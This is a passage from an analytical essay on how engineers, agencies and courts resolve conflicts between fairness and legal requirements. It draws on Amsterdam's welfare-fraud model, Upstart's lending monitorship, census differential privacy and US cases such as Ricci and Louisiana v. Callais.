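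## What do engineers and the organisations that employ them decide?

A legislature can impose two conflicting requirements without ranking them, and years may pass before a court has to decide which takes priority. The people who build a system cannot wait that long, because it needs settings such as cut-offs and weights before it can run. If nobody with legal authority has chosen those settings, engineers and their managers must choose them, often by a deadline. Amsterdam's welfare office, the American lender Upstart and the US Census Bureau all made such choices, and unusually detailed records of them are public.

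### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to help decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine, a decision caseworkers had been making themselves. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, outperform the caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The city set most of these goals itself and had to decide how to measure bias.

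The model scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged any score above 0.56. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn any prejudice in the old process.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

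| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city chose to equalize the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last, which corresponds to predictive parity, because it thought using that measure would put too much weight on the model's efficiency and too little on its effect on vulnerable groups.

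The city's measure is easy to confuse with the false positive rate in the third row. By the table's figures, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each whole group, it would pass the city's test. But among applicants who needed no investigation, it would wrongly flag about 26% of the Dutch and 34% of the non-Dutch.

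#### Correcting the model

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff check the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

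The team expected the city to cancel the project unless they fixed the bias, so they reweighted the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else. Among those who had not needed it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between non-Western applicants' characteristics and errors. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups.

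Other disparities grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children, and that gap also widened substantially. The city later told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The theorems rule out perfect equality on all the fairness measures, but a model with large gaps can sometimes improve on several at once, so Lighthouse overstates the trade-off when it calls it mathematically guaranteed. The result here is still unsurprising, because flags for non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags for Dutch applicants. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging non-Dutch applicants means fewer of them are flagged wrongly, but it also makes the remaining flags even more reliable, which tends to widen that gap.

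#### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed. Chance may account for part of the reversal, because there were so few applications.

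#### Who could stop it

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, all of which approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, but the city went ahead. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

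The council objected to the whole project, and no choice of fairness measure could have answered that objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also made the more technical objection that reweighting by nationality might still leave the model unfair to, say, migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

Amsterdam's elected city council had little say either. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was being informed rather than asked to vote.

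The project's manager and others wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in November 2023 that he had decided to end the pilot. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with so much bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also attributes the project's end to political pressure. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

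The engineers could therefore choose how to measure fairness but not decide whether the result was good enough. Groot Wassink's decision also put the caseworkers back in charge, although the city's test had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city has promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. The city's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among its advantages.

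### How much accuracy Upstart had to give up

Upstart runs an online platform that assesses applicants for consumer loans, which banks and investors fund. Its model uses information about applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges or colleges with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings. In December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model.

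The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the firm to look for less discriminatory alternatives that would "maintain" the model's predictiveness. The parties never agreed how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still meet that condition.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) applied a test for lending much like Title VII's for employment, in which a justified practice must give way to a less discriminatory alternative. Under official commentary on the lending rules, the alternative must "reasonably" meet the business need as well as the existing practice does. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while others require only that it serve the need. No court or agency had set a numerical threshold for how well the alternative must perform.

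#### The search for alternatives

The monitor first had to decide when a disparity was large enough to matter. It compared approval rates much as under the four-fifths rule, but with a stricter threshold of 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants fell below that threshold.

The monitor then used an optimizer to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. For each new model it measured the disparities and the prediction error, using a score of Upstart's own that the public reports do not define. Higher scores mean larger errors. It discarded most of the alternatives because they lost too much accuracy or didn't reduce the disparities. Two were left for serious comparison:

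| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models raised approval rates for Black applicants. Model 4 raised them more, enough to bring every group to at least 0.90. Upstart would have gained from either model, because it collects a fee on each accepted loan. The banks and investors would have borne the direct losses, although Upstart could suffer later if they took their money elsewhere. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor had evidence that the model predicted too many defaults, so the true losses could be smaller.

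#### Two ways to compare models

The monitor decided how much extra error was acceptable by looking at how uncertain the existing model's accuracy was. Upstart tests a model by dividing its past loans into parts, training the model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this for every part. The error differs from test to test, and the monitor calculated that the average over five tests had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that about 68% of the time a new set of tests would give an average within 10 points of the reported one. It would have recommended any alternative within that range that met its other conditions; Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not.

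Upstart instead compared the two models on the same data each time. Suppose the existing model has errors of 100, 120, 90, 110 and 80 in five tests, and an alternative's error is exactly 5 points higher in each. Under Upstart's approach, the alternative is reliably less accurate, so the company need not adopt it. The alternative is acceptable under the monitor's approach, however, because the 5-point difference is smaller than the standard error of the existing model's average, which is about 7 points.

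Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is more accurate than another, but it doesn't show whether the difference matters. The monitor had some evidence that small differences might not matter. In one experiment, an alternative model that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from a later quarter. The monitor treated this result cautiously, partly because it had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's variables.

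The monitor also argued that Upstart had implicitly accepted this range of performance when it adopted the existing model. This argument seems weaker, because accepting that a model's performance may vary does not mean accepting a model that performs worse on average. The range also depends on the amount of testing. With 15 tests it would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just qualify, even though it would cost the lenders no more than before. If the monitor had used a 95% range instead of a 68% one, Model 4 would have qualified too.

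How a lender treats accuracy in other contexts may be a better guide. The monitor noted that some lenders let a standard measure of accuracy fall by 5% before they rebuild a model, and that such a lender could hardly call the same drop unacceptable when the change causing it would reduce a racial disparity. Upstart usually updates its model only if the error falls by at least one point. By the same reasoning, it would struggle to object to a loss of less than one point, but Model 2's loss was nearly five times that threshold.

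#### The impasse

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future models. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that the company adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but refused the one about accuracy. Upstart argued that its business depends on offering investors the most accurate predictions possible. The monitor replied that a company unwilling to accept any loss of accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a less discriminatory model, because engineers have already tuned the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

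Citing operating costs, Upstart also planned to use a newer search technique only when a group's approval ratio fell below 0.80. It would normally use a more traditional technique when the ratio was between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart proposed a special programme of cheaper credit for disadvantaged applicants, which American lending law permits, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

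The monitorship ended in March 2024 without an agreement. The monitor could only make recommendations, so Upstart kept its preferred tolerance. The parties did agree that regulators should publish clearer guidance on when a lender must adopt an alternative.

### Noise in the 2020 census

Federal law requires the Census Bureau both to keep people's answers confidential and to give the states detailed population counts for drawing electoral districts. Exact counts for very small areas can reveal a person's answers. If a block has only one resident over 80, a table of age by race discloses that person's race. With enough tables, an attacker can treat each published figure as an equation and work out many of the underlying records. The Bureau's earlier methods included swapping records between areas and withholding some figures. The Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements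 to Differential Privacy* reports that the protections used in 2010 could no longer withstand such an attack.

For 2020 the Bureau adopted *differential privacy*, which adds random positive or negative amounts, called noise, to the counts before publication. A block with 12 residents might appear to have 10 or 15. A number called the *privacy-loss budget*, written ε (epsilon), controls the amount of noise. A larger budget means more accurate tables and less privacy.

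In the simplest version, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy budget and e is about 2.718. The average error in a single count is 1/ε people, which is ten people for a budget of 0.1 and one person for a budget of 1. The Bureau's method was more complicated and had to divide the budget among many tables and geographic levels.

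The statutes set no value for ε. The Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee chose it. According to the Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*, this committee consists only of senior career executives, so it has no elected members or political appointees. It increased the budget twice:

| | People | Housing units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four sets of test data | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
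| Test data of April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Final decision of June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 |

The Census Bureau made the first increase after more than 600 experimental runs (*New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). Engineers judged the results against accuracy targets based on how the Justice Department uses census data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in elections. The Bureau announced that the April data met or exceeded those targets (2021). The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives.

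The committee still raised the budget again after the public commented on the April data. A main theme of the comments was accuracy for American Indian and Alaska Native tribal areas, according to a July presentation by the Census Bureau (2021). Most of the increase went to total population and to race and ethnicity for block groups (clusters of neighbouring blocks) and larger areas, as described in *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (Census Bureau, 2021). A budget of 12.2 had already met the committee's targets, so the committee gave up more privacy than those targets required.

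The formal privacy guarantee became much weaker. In the simple version of differential privacy, a budget of 4.5 allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to 90, while a budget of 19.61 allows a factor of up to about 330 million. These are worst-case limits on everything an attacker might learn from all the tables together, and the actual risk to most people is much lower. But a legislator who heard only that the census used differential privacy would not know how strong the guarantee was.

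The timetable also limited what the committee could decide. States were waiting for the data so they could draw their districts, and the Bureau estimated that returning to a system based on traditional methods would take at least six months. By the spring of 2021, there was little time left to reconsider the method, so the practical question was how much noise to add.

#### Lawsuits and the 2026 restrictions

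Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy in its redistricting data. A three-judge federal court denied an injunction that June, and Alabama later dropped the case, which left the committee's choice of privacy-loss budget in place.

Another challenge to the 2020 census, brought in 2025 by plaintiffs including a student Republican group in Florida, had reached the Supreme Court by October 2026. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* asks the Court to uphold a lower court's judgment. It presents two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge statistical imputation (filling in missing information with estimates), and whether they sued too late. Neither question is about added noise, so the Court could decide the case without considering how the Bureau balanced privacy and accuracy.

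By then the Commerce Department, to which the Bureau belongs, had intervened. In the summer of 2026 it restricted the Bureau's use of "noise infusion", a group of methods that protect data by adding noise. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that the Bureau may publish less data as a result. The Bureau still has a duty of confidentiality, so if it cannot add noise to a small count, it may have to withhold the count. Career officials could choose the budget in 2021 only because their department had left the choice to them.

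### Choosing a metric in ordinary practice

Most systems get far less scrutiny than these three. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as choosing one metric, calculating it on test data and comparing the result with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. The practitioner must also choose which groups to compare. Each of these choices can change whether a system is judged fair, as Amsterdam's four measures show.

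Ferrara mainly criticises this procedure for ignoring chance. A fixed threshold often flags random differences in small groups and can miss real ones in large groups. Suppose a tool approves 6 of 10 applicants in one group and 4 of 10 in another. The ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but changing one decision in each group would make the approval rates equal. With 100,000 people in each group, a ratio of 0.85 would pass even though chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify groups too small to support any conclusion. These tests would make an audit more reliable, but somebody would still have to choose the metric and decide how large a disparity to tolerate.

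Some organisations never choose a metric. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. In American lending, Relman Colfax found that some companies had tested their models for years and others perhaps not at all. An organisation that does not test still ends up with some disparities, usually those that come with the most accurate model.

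Missing data also limit what a conscientious engineer can do. Upstart's monitor had to estimate applicants' race, and its estimates for American Indian and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so it could not check for disparities affecting them. Any creditworthy applicants whom Upstart had rejected were missing from the training data, so later models could repeat the old model's mistakes.

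### Hiring software from several suppliers

Amsterdam built its own model, and Upstart had full control of the one it offered to banks. Employers, however, often combine a résumé parser and a ranking model from different suppliers, and may set only the cut-off themselves. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research and regulation on such supply chains and concluded that every participant may believe it is complying even though the combined system produces biased results.

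Suppose a parser often misreads the dates on foreign résumés and so shows long gaps in continuous careers. Its supplier tests how many fields it reads correctly and finds few errors. A ranking model then marks applicants down for gaps. Its supplier has tested the model on clean data and found no disparity. The employer interviews only the top 5%, so even a small penalty removes most of the affected applicants. Each company could produce a reassuring test result without any of them having tested how the whole process treats immigrant applicants.

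Legal responsibility usually falls on the employer, since American employment law developed when employers controlled the whole hiring process. But employers often receive only a high-level summary of the software and cannot inspect how it works. Suppliers can inspect their own products but may not know who applies or how the employer has set the cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi's evidence supports the claim that these companies have little reason to give an outside auditor access to the combined system, and that trade secrecy gives suppliers an excuse to refuse. They also argue that nobody could audit the whole system even if all the companies cooperated, because none of them can see enough of it. That is too strong as a general claim, since companies willing to share everything could give an auditor the access needed.

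The employer may also not know that anyone has chosen between fairness criteria. A supplier that has tuned its ranking model to equalize selection rates has already given up something else, such as equal error rates, for every customer. An employer who would have preferred a different compromise won't know to ask for one.

Updates make it harder to say who is responsible. Suppliers retrain their models and employers adjust their cut-offs throughout the year, but New York's law requires only an annual audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi found no guidance on whether a small change requires a new assessment, so a published audit may describe a version of the system that is no longer in use.

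They recommend auditing the complete system as the employer uses it, monitoring it continuously, and requiring suppliers to disclose their approach to fairness. Disclosure looks like the easiest to introduce, because a supplier can state which criterion it used without revealing its code. Employers could then also reject products whose compromises they could not defend in court. A small employer with little bargaining power might still have to accept whatever compromise the available products make.

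## How do courts choose which requirement gives way?

Courts usually consider a conflict only after an engineer, an agency or a legislature has settled it in practice and somebody has sued. Unlike engineers, judges have to explain their choices in public. They have general rules, some dating back to Roman law, for resolving conflicts between laws. But these rules leave many conflicts unresolved, and in the main American equality cases judges have relied more on reinterpreting one of the requirements.

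### Higher, later and more specific laws

Courts use three main rules, known by their Latin names. *Lex superior* means that higher law beats lower law, so a constitution overrides a statute and a statute overrides a regulation. Federal law displaces conflicting state law in the United States on the same principle. *Lex posterior* means that a later law beats an earlier one of the same rank, because a legislature may change its mind. *Lex specialis* means that a specific law beats a general one, because legislators who wrote a rule for a particular situation probably wanted it to apply there.

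Before using these rules, judges try to interpret the laws so that both can be followed. Suppose one statute requires judges to consider a risk score before releasing a defendant, and another forbids them to detain anyone "on the basis of group statistics". A court could hold that judges may consider a score as long as they have some other reason for detention. Both statutes would remain in force, but the second would restrict detention less than its supporters may have wanted. Interpreting laws to avoid a conflict can therefore have the same practical effect as ranking them.

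The rule favoring the later law can conflict with the rule favoring the more specific one, as it did in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In 1972 Congress banned racial discrimination in federal employment. Non-Native employees of the bureau argued that the later law had repealed the preference, and a lower court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It reasoned that a general statute does not cancel a specific one, whichever came first, unless Congress clearly intended it to.

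American courts therefore tend to favor the more specific law over the newer one, but they still have to decide which law is more specific. In *Mancari*, the 1934 law was specific about the employer and the 1972 law about the conduct. The Court also described the preference as political rather than racial because it served tribal self-government, and if that is right, the two laws hardly conflicted.

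### Rankings and ties

*Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981), by the legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson, examines what a judge can do when the norms in a legal code are inconsistent. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a judge who tried to apply the whole code could justify any ruling. The judge can instead apply a consistent part of it. To lose as little law as possible, the judge should leave out only norms that would each bring back a contradiction if restored. There is usually more than one way to do this, and a ranking of the norms can determine which one the judge uses.

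Suppose the constitution requires a risk tool to have equal false positive rates for groups A and B, a single statute requires equal predictive values and equal false negative rates, and the tool can meet only two of the three requirements. The judge cannot drop equal false positive rates, because the constitution ranks above the statute. But the two statutory requirements have the same rank and date, and neither is more specific, so these criteria don't determine which of the two to drop.

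The judge's choice between them still matters greatly. In the running example, keeping predictive values equal could mean missing most people in group A who will have the outcome, while keeping false negative rates equal could mean wrongly flagging four times as many people in group B.

A complete ranking of norms would prevent ties, because a judge could start at the top, keep each norm that is consistent with those already kept, and reach only one result. But legal systems rank norms only in broad layers, so two sections of one statute usually have equal rank. Legislators can write a finer ranking into the law, as Florida has for its redistricting standards, but they seldom do.

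In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Alchourrón, Makinson and the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed a cautious way to handle ties, which keeps only what the best remaining options have in common. In the example, the judge would keep equal false positive rates and drop both statutory requirements. This favours neither, but it gives up two requirements when giving up one would be enough. A judge who wants to save one has to supply the missing ranking between them.

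### Deferring to an agency

Judges can also let an agency reconcile two statutes. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Assn. of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007) concerned Arizona's application to take over issuing water pollution permits from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA "shall approve" such an application unless the state fails one of nine criteria, and nobody disputed that Arizona met them all. But the Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are unlikely to jeopardize protected species. Arizona had 60 threatened and endangered species, according to ELR's case summary, *National Ass'n of Home Builders v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2007). Environmental groups feared that once the state issued the permits, builders would no longer face federal review of their effects on wildlife.

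The Endangered Species Act dates from 1973, a year after the relevant part of the Clean Water Act, so the rule that a later statute prevails favoured the species duty. But the Court decided 5–4 for the EPA. The majority reasoned that applying the species duty would add a tenth criterion to the Clean Water Act's list of nine, and so partly repeal that Act without Congress having said so.

The majority avoided that result by relying on a regulation from the two federal wildlife agencies, which limits the species duty to actions over which an agency has discretion. Once Arizona met the nine criteria, the EPA had no discretion left, so the duty did not apply. The Court accepted the regulation under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

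The environmental side denied that there was a conflict. Mike Senatore of Defenders of Wildlife told the planning newsletter CP&DR that the EPA had complied with both statutes in the past. If so, the EPA could have consulted the wildlife agencies. A real conflict would have arisen only if the agencies had concluded that the transfer would jeopardize a species. One statute would then have required the EPA to approve the application and the other to refuse it. The majority settled that conflict in advance by reading the law to require approval.

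Mapes, in a comment named after the case, warns that the ruling's treatment of non-discretionary actions could greatly weaken species protection elsewhere, even though the ruling could seem unimportant because 46 states already controlled their permits. The word "shall" appears throughout federal law, and every mandatory duty is a possible exception to the Endangered Species Act.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute, and while they may learn from an agency's view, they need not accept it merely because the text is ambiguous. This changes less for conflicts between statutes, because in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) the Court had already refused to defer to an agency that read its own statute in a way that limited another one it did not administer. The Court also stated in *Loper Bright* that earlier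 rulings based on *Chevron* remain binding, so the result in *Home Builders* stands. In new cases, judges will decide how two statutes fit together unless Congress has given the agency discretion to do so.

### New Haven's promotion tests

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the two requirements came from the same statute. Title VII bans disparate treatment and also disparate impact, and neither ban outranks the other. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, tested 118 firefighters for promotion to captain or lieutenant. The Supreme Court gives these results:

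| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the captain test | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Took the lieutenant test | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 (58.1%) | 6 (31.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The pass rates for Black and Hispanic candidates were between 34% and 59% of the white rate, below the four-fifths guideline. Some firefighters threatened to sue the city for discrimination if it used the results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. The city discarded the results, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have won promotion sued for disparate treatment.

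The city said it had rejected the results only to avoid a disparate-impact suit. The Court responded that the city had still rejected them because the successful candidates were white, which would be unlawful without some justification. The Court therefore had to decide when fear of violating the ban on disparate impact could justify violating the ban on intentional racial discrimination.

In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighters who sued argued that an employer may never intentionally discriminate by race to avoid disparate-impact liability, or may do so only if it would otherwise violate the disparate-impact ban. The Supreme Court thought the first rule ignored Congress's decision to ban both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. It rejected the second because employers can rarely be certain that they are violating the ban, and would stop trying to fix their own practices. The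 city argued that a good-faith belief that its action was needed to comply should be enough. The Court feared that employers would then throw out sound tests at the first sign of a racial disparity, which would create quotas in practice.

The Court adopted a standard between these by 5–4. An employer may take a race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The phrase came from constitutional cases about government programmes to remedy past discrimination.

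New Haven did not meet this standard. Unequal pass rates establish only the first step of a disparate-impact case. The Court saw no strong evidence that the tests were unrelated to the job or that an equally valid alternative with less impact was available. The company that wrote the tests had interviewed officers, accompanied them on duty and drawn its questions from material the department approved. The written test counted for 60% of the score and the oral test for 40%. Weighting the written test at 30% and the oral test at 70% would have let the city consider two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain, but the Court found no evidence that this was an equally good way to choose officers.

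Under the ruling, the ban on disparate treatment prevails unless the employer has strong evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The ruling doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, so an employer still has to predict whether a judge will find it sufficient. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have required only good cause to believe that the test would not survive a legal challenge, which would have allowed more employers to discard their tests.

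Timing also mattered to the majority. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, told the city that he had spent more than $1,000 and studied 8 to 13 hours a day to prepare. The Court held that candidates who have taken a test have a legitimate expectation that the employer will use it. Employers therefore have a reason to look for disparities in a trial run, before anyone's promotion depends on the results.

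The Court also tried to protect the city from the opposite lawsuit. If Black firefighters sued over the test results, the city could answer that discarding the results would have exposed it to disparate-treatment liability. But in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* (2011), a federal appeals court still let a Black firefighter challenge the 60% weight on the written test.

*Ricci* did not decide whether the disparate-impact ban itself violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, a question Justice Scalia said the Court would eventually have to answer. If the ban does, no amount of evidence could justify an employer's race-based action to comply with the ban. The Court faced a similar question about voting in 2026.

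### Louisiana's congressional map

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) arose from two lower-court rulings that imposed conflicting requirements on the state. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids election practices that result in members of a racial group having less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives they choose. Since *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), courts had sometimes read this to require a *majority-minority district*, where most voters belong to a racial minority. But the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restricts the use of race in drawing districts, and a map that violates this restriction is called a *racial gerrymander*.

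About a third of Louisiana's people are Black. In 2022 the legislature adopted a map in which one of the state's six congressional districts had a Black majority. Black voters and civil rights groups sued, and a federal judge in the Middle District of Louisiana held that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second such district. The 2022 election took place while the case was on hold for the Supreme Court to consider a similar one from Alabama. An appeals court then gave the legislature time to draw a new map. If the legislature refused, the judge would probably impose one.

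The legislature drew a second majority-Black district that ran about 250 miles from Shreveport in the northwest to Baton Rouge in the southeast. Another group of voters challenged it in the Western District of Louisiana, and two of the three judges who heard the case found it was a racial gerrymander.

The two rulings did not strictly make compliance impossible. The plaintiffs in the first case had proposed a different second district, which joined Baton Rouge and Lafayette to rural areas in the northeast, and the first judge thought its shape reasonable. The second court might have accepted it too, although nobody tested that. Louisiana rejected it because Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican, would probably have lost her seat. The legislators wanted to protect her and two Republican leaders, Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise. So part of the conflict came from a political goal that the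 law did not require.

#### How the Court removed the conflict

On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the new map 6–3. Writing for the majority, Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that the state had deliberately used race, which the Constitution permits only for a compelling reason. For more than 30 years, the Court had assumed that complying with the Voting Rights Act could be such a reason. It had also assumed that a state needed only a strong basis in evidence to think the Act required it to use race, the same standard as in *Ricci*. The Court now held that compliance is a compelling reason only if the Act, properly interpreted, actually requires the district.

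It then interpreted the Act narrowly. Section 2 compares minority voters' opportunity with that of "other members of the electorate". Any voter's chance of electing a favourite candidate depends on who else lives in the district, and so on how the state draws its map. The opinion compares mapmaking to an algorithm. The law sets some parameters, such as the number of districts and their nearly equal populations. The legislature chooses and ranks the others, perhaps to keep counties whole, protect incumbents or help a political party. On this reading, Section 2 entitles minority voters to "nothing less and nothing more" than the opportunity this process gives them.

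The majority also relied on higher law. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only intentional racial discrimination in voting. The majority concluded that Congress could not use that power to ban disparate impact alone, and cited the courts' duty to prefer readings that avoid constitutional problems. Under its reading, a state violates section 2 only if the evidence strongly suggests that it intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The first map had not violated section 2, so Louisiana had no compelling reason to draw the second.

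On this reading, section 2 and the Constitution had never conflicted, so neither formally gave way. In practice, section 2 lost most of its force in redistricting cases. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have held that section 2 does not cover districting at all.

The ruling also shows that following a court gives a state little protection. New Haven had lost because it could not show that it would probably be liable, but Louisiana lost despite a federal judge's opinion that it probably was. The majority called the state's response understandable but unconstitutional.

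#### The map that plaintiffs must now produce

Plaintiffs in these cases have long had to submit a sample map to show that another majority-minority district is possible. The Court kept the steps of the *Gingles* test but changed what plaintiffs must prove at each one:

| | Before *Callais* | After *Callais* |
|---|---|---|
| Sample map | Contains a reasonably shaped majority-minority district | Must also avoid using race and meet all the state's lawful goals |
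| Voting patterns | Racial groups prefer different candidates | The difference must remain after accounting for party |
| Other circumstances | Include past discrimination and its lasting effects | Mainly intentional discrimination in the present |

The change to the first step matters most, because each goal the state adds can shrink the set of acceptable maps but never enlarge it. Suppose a computer draws a million maps without using race, and 10,000 of them contain an additional majority-Black district. If one in ten of these meets the state's standard of compactness, 1,000 are left. If the state has three more goals, each independent of the others and met by one map in ten, one map is left, and a fifth such goal would probably rule it out.

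Political goals can eliminate the maps much faster because they are correlated with race. If Black voters mostly support Democrats and white voters mostly support Republicans, a state's goal of winning six Republican seats out of six rules out nearly every map with a majority-Black district. The Court expressly allows such goals, including a specific margin of victory for an incumbent, and requires the plaintiffs' map to achieve them "just as well" as the state's. Read literally, this means a sample map fails if it gives an incumbent an 11-point advantage when the state intended 12.

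The majority answers that modern software can generate millions of maps, so plaintiffs can easily find a suitable one if it exists. This addresses the difficulty of searching, but the state's goals may rule out every suitable map, and even a very large search can miss one that exists. Because the plaintiffs have the burden of proof, the state wins whether no such map exists or the search misses it.

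In Louisiana's case, the first group of plaintiffs proposed a map that kept every incumbent in their own district, so no two had to compete. The Court held that this did not protect every incumbent, because the map put Letlow in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans, and the Court reasoned that she would lose there.

#### The dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, begins with an imaginary state. A circular county in the middle is one district, 90% Black, and the five districts around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a different white area. If the districts have equal populations, the slices are even and everyone is either Black or white, each new district is about 23%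 Black. Black voters, who used to choose one of the state's six representatives, no longer choose any.

The plaintiffs could satisfy the first step of the old test with a picture of the original district. Under the new test, the state only has to reply that it wanted six safe Republican seats. No map with a majority-Black district can produce those, so the claim fails. Kagan argues that a claim can fail in the same way even when everyone supports one party. If Black, Hispanic and white voters in Harlem prefer different Democrats, the state could still cite an incumbent's safety or a wish to keep the core of an old district.

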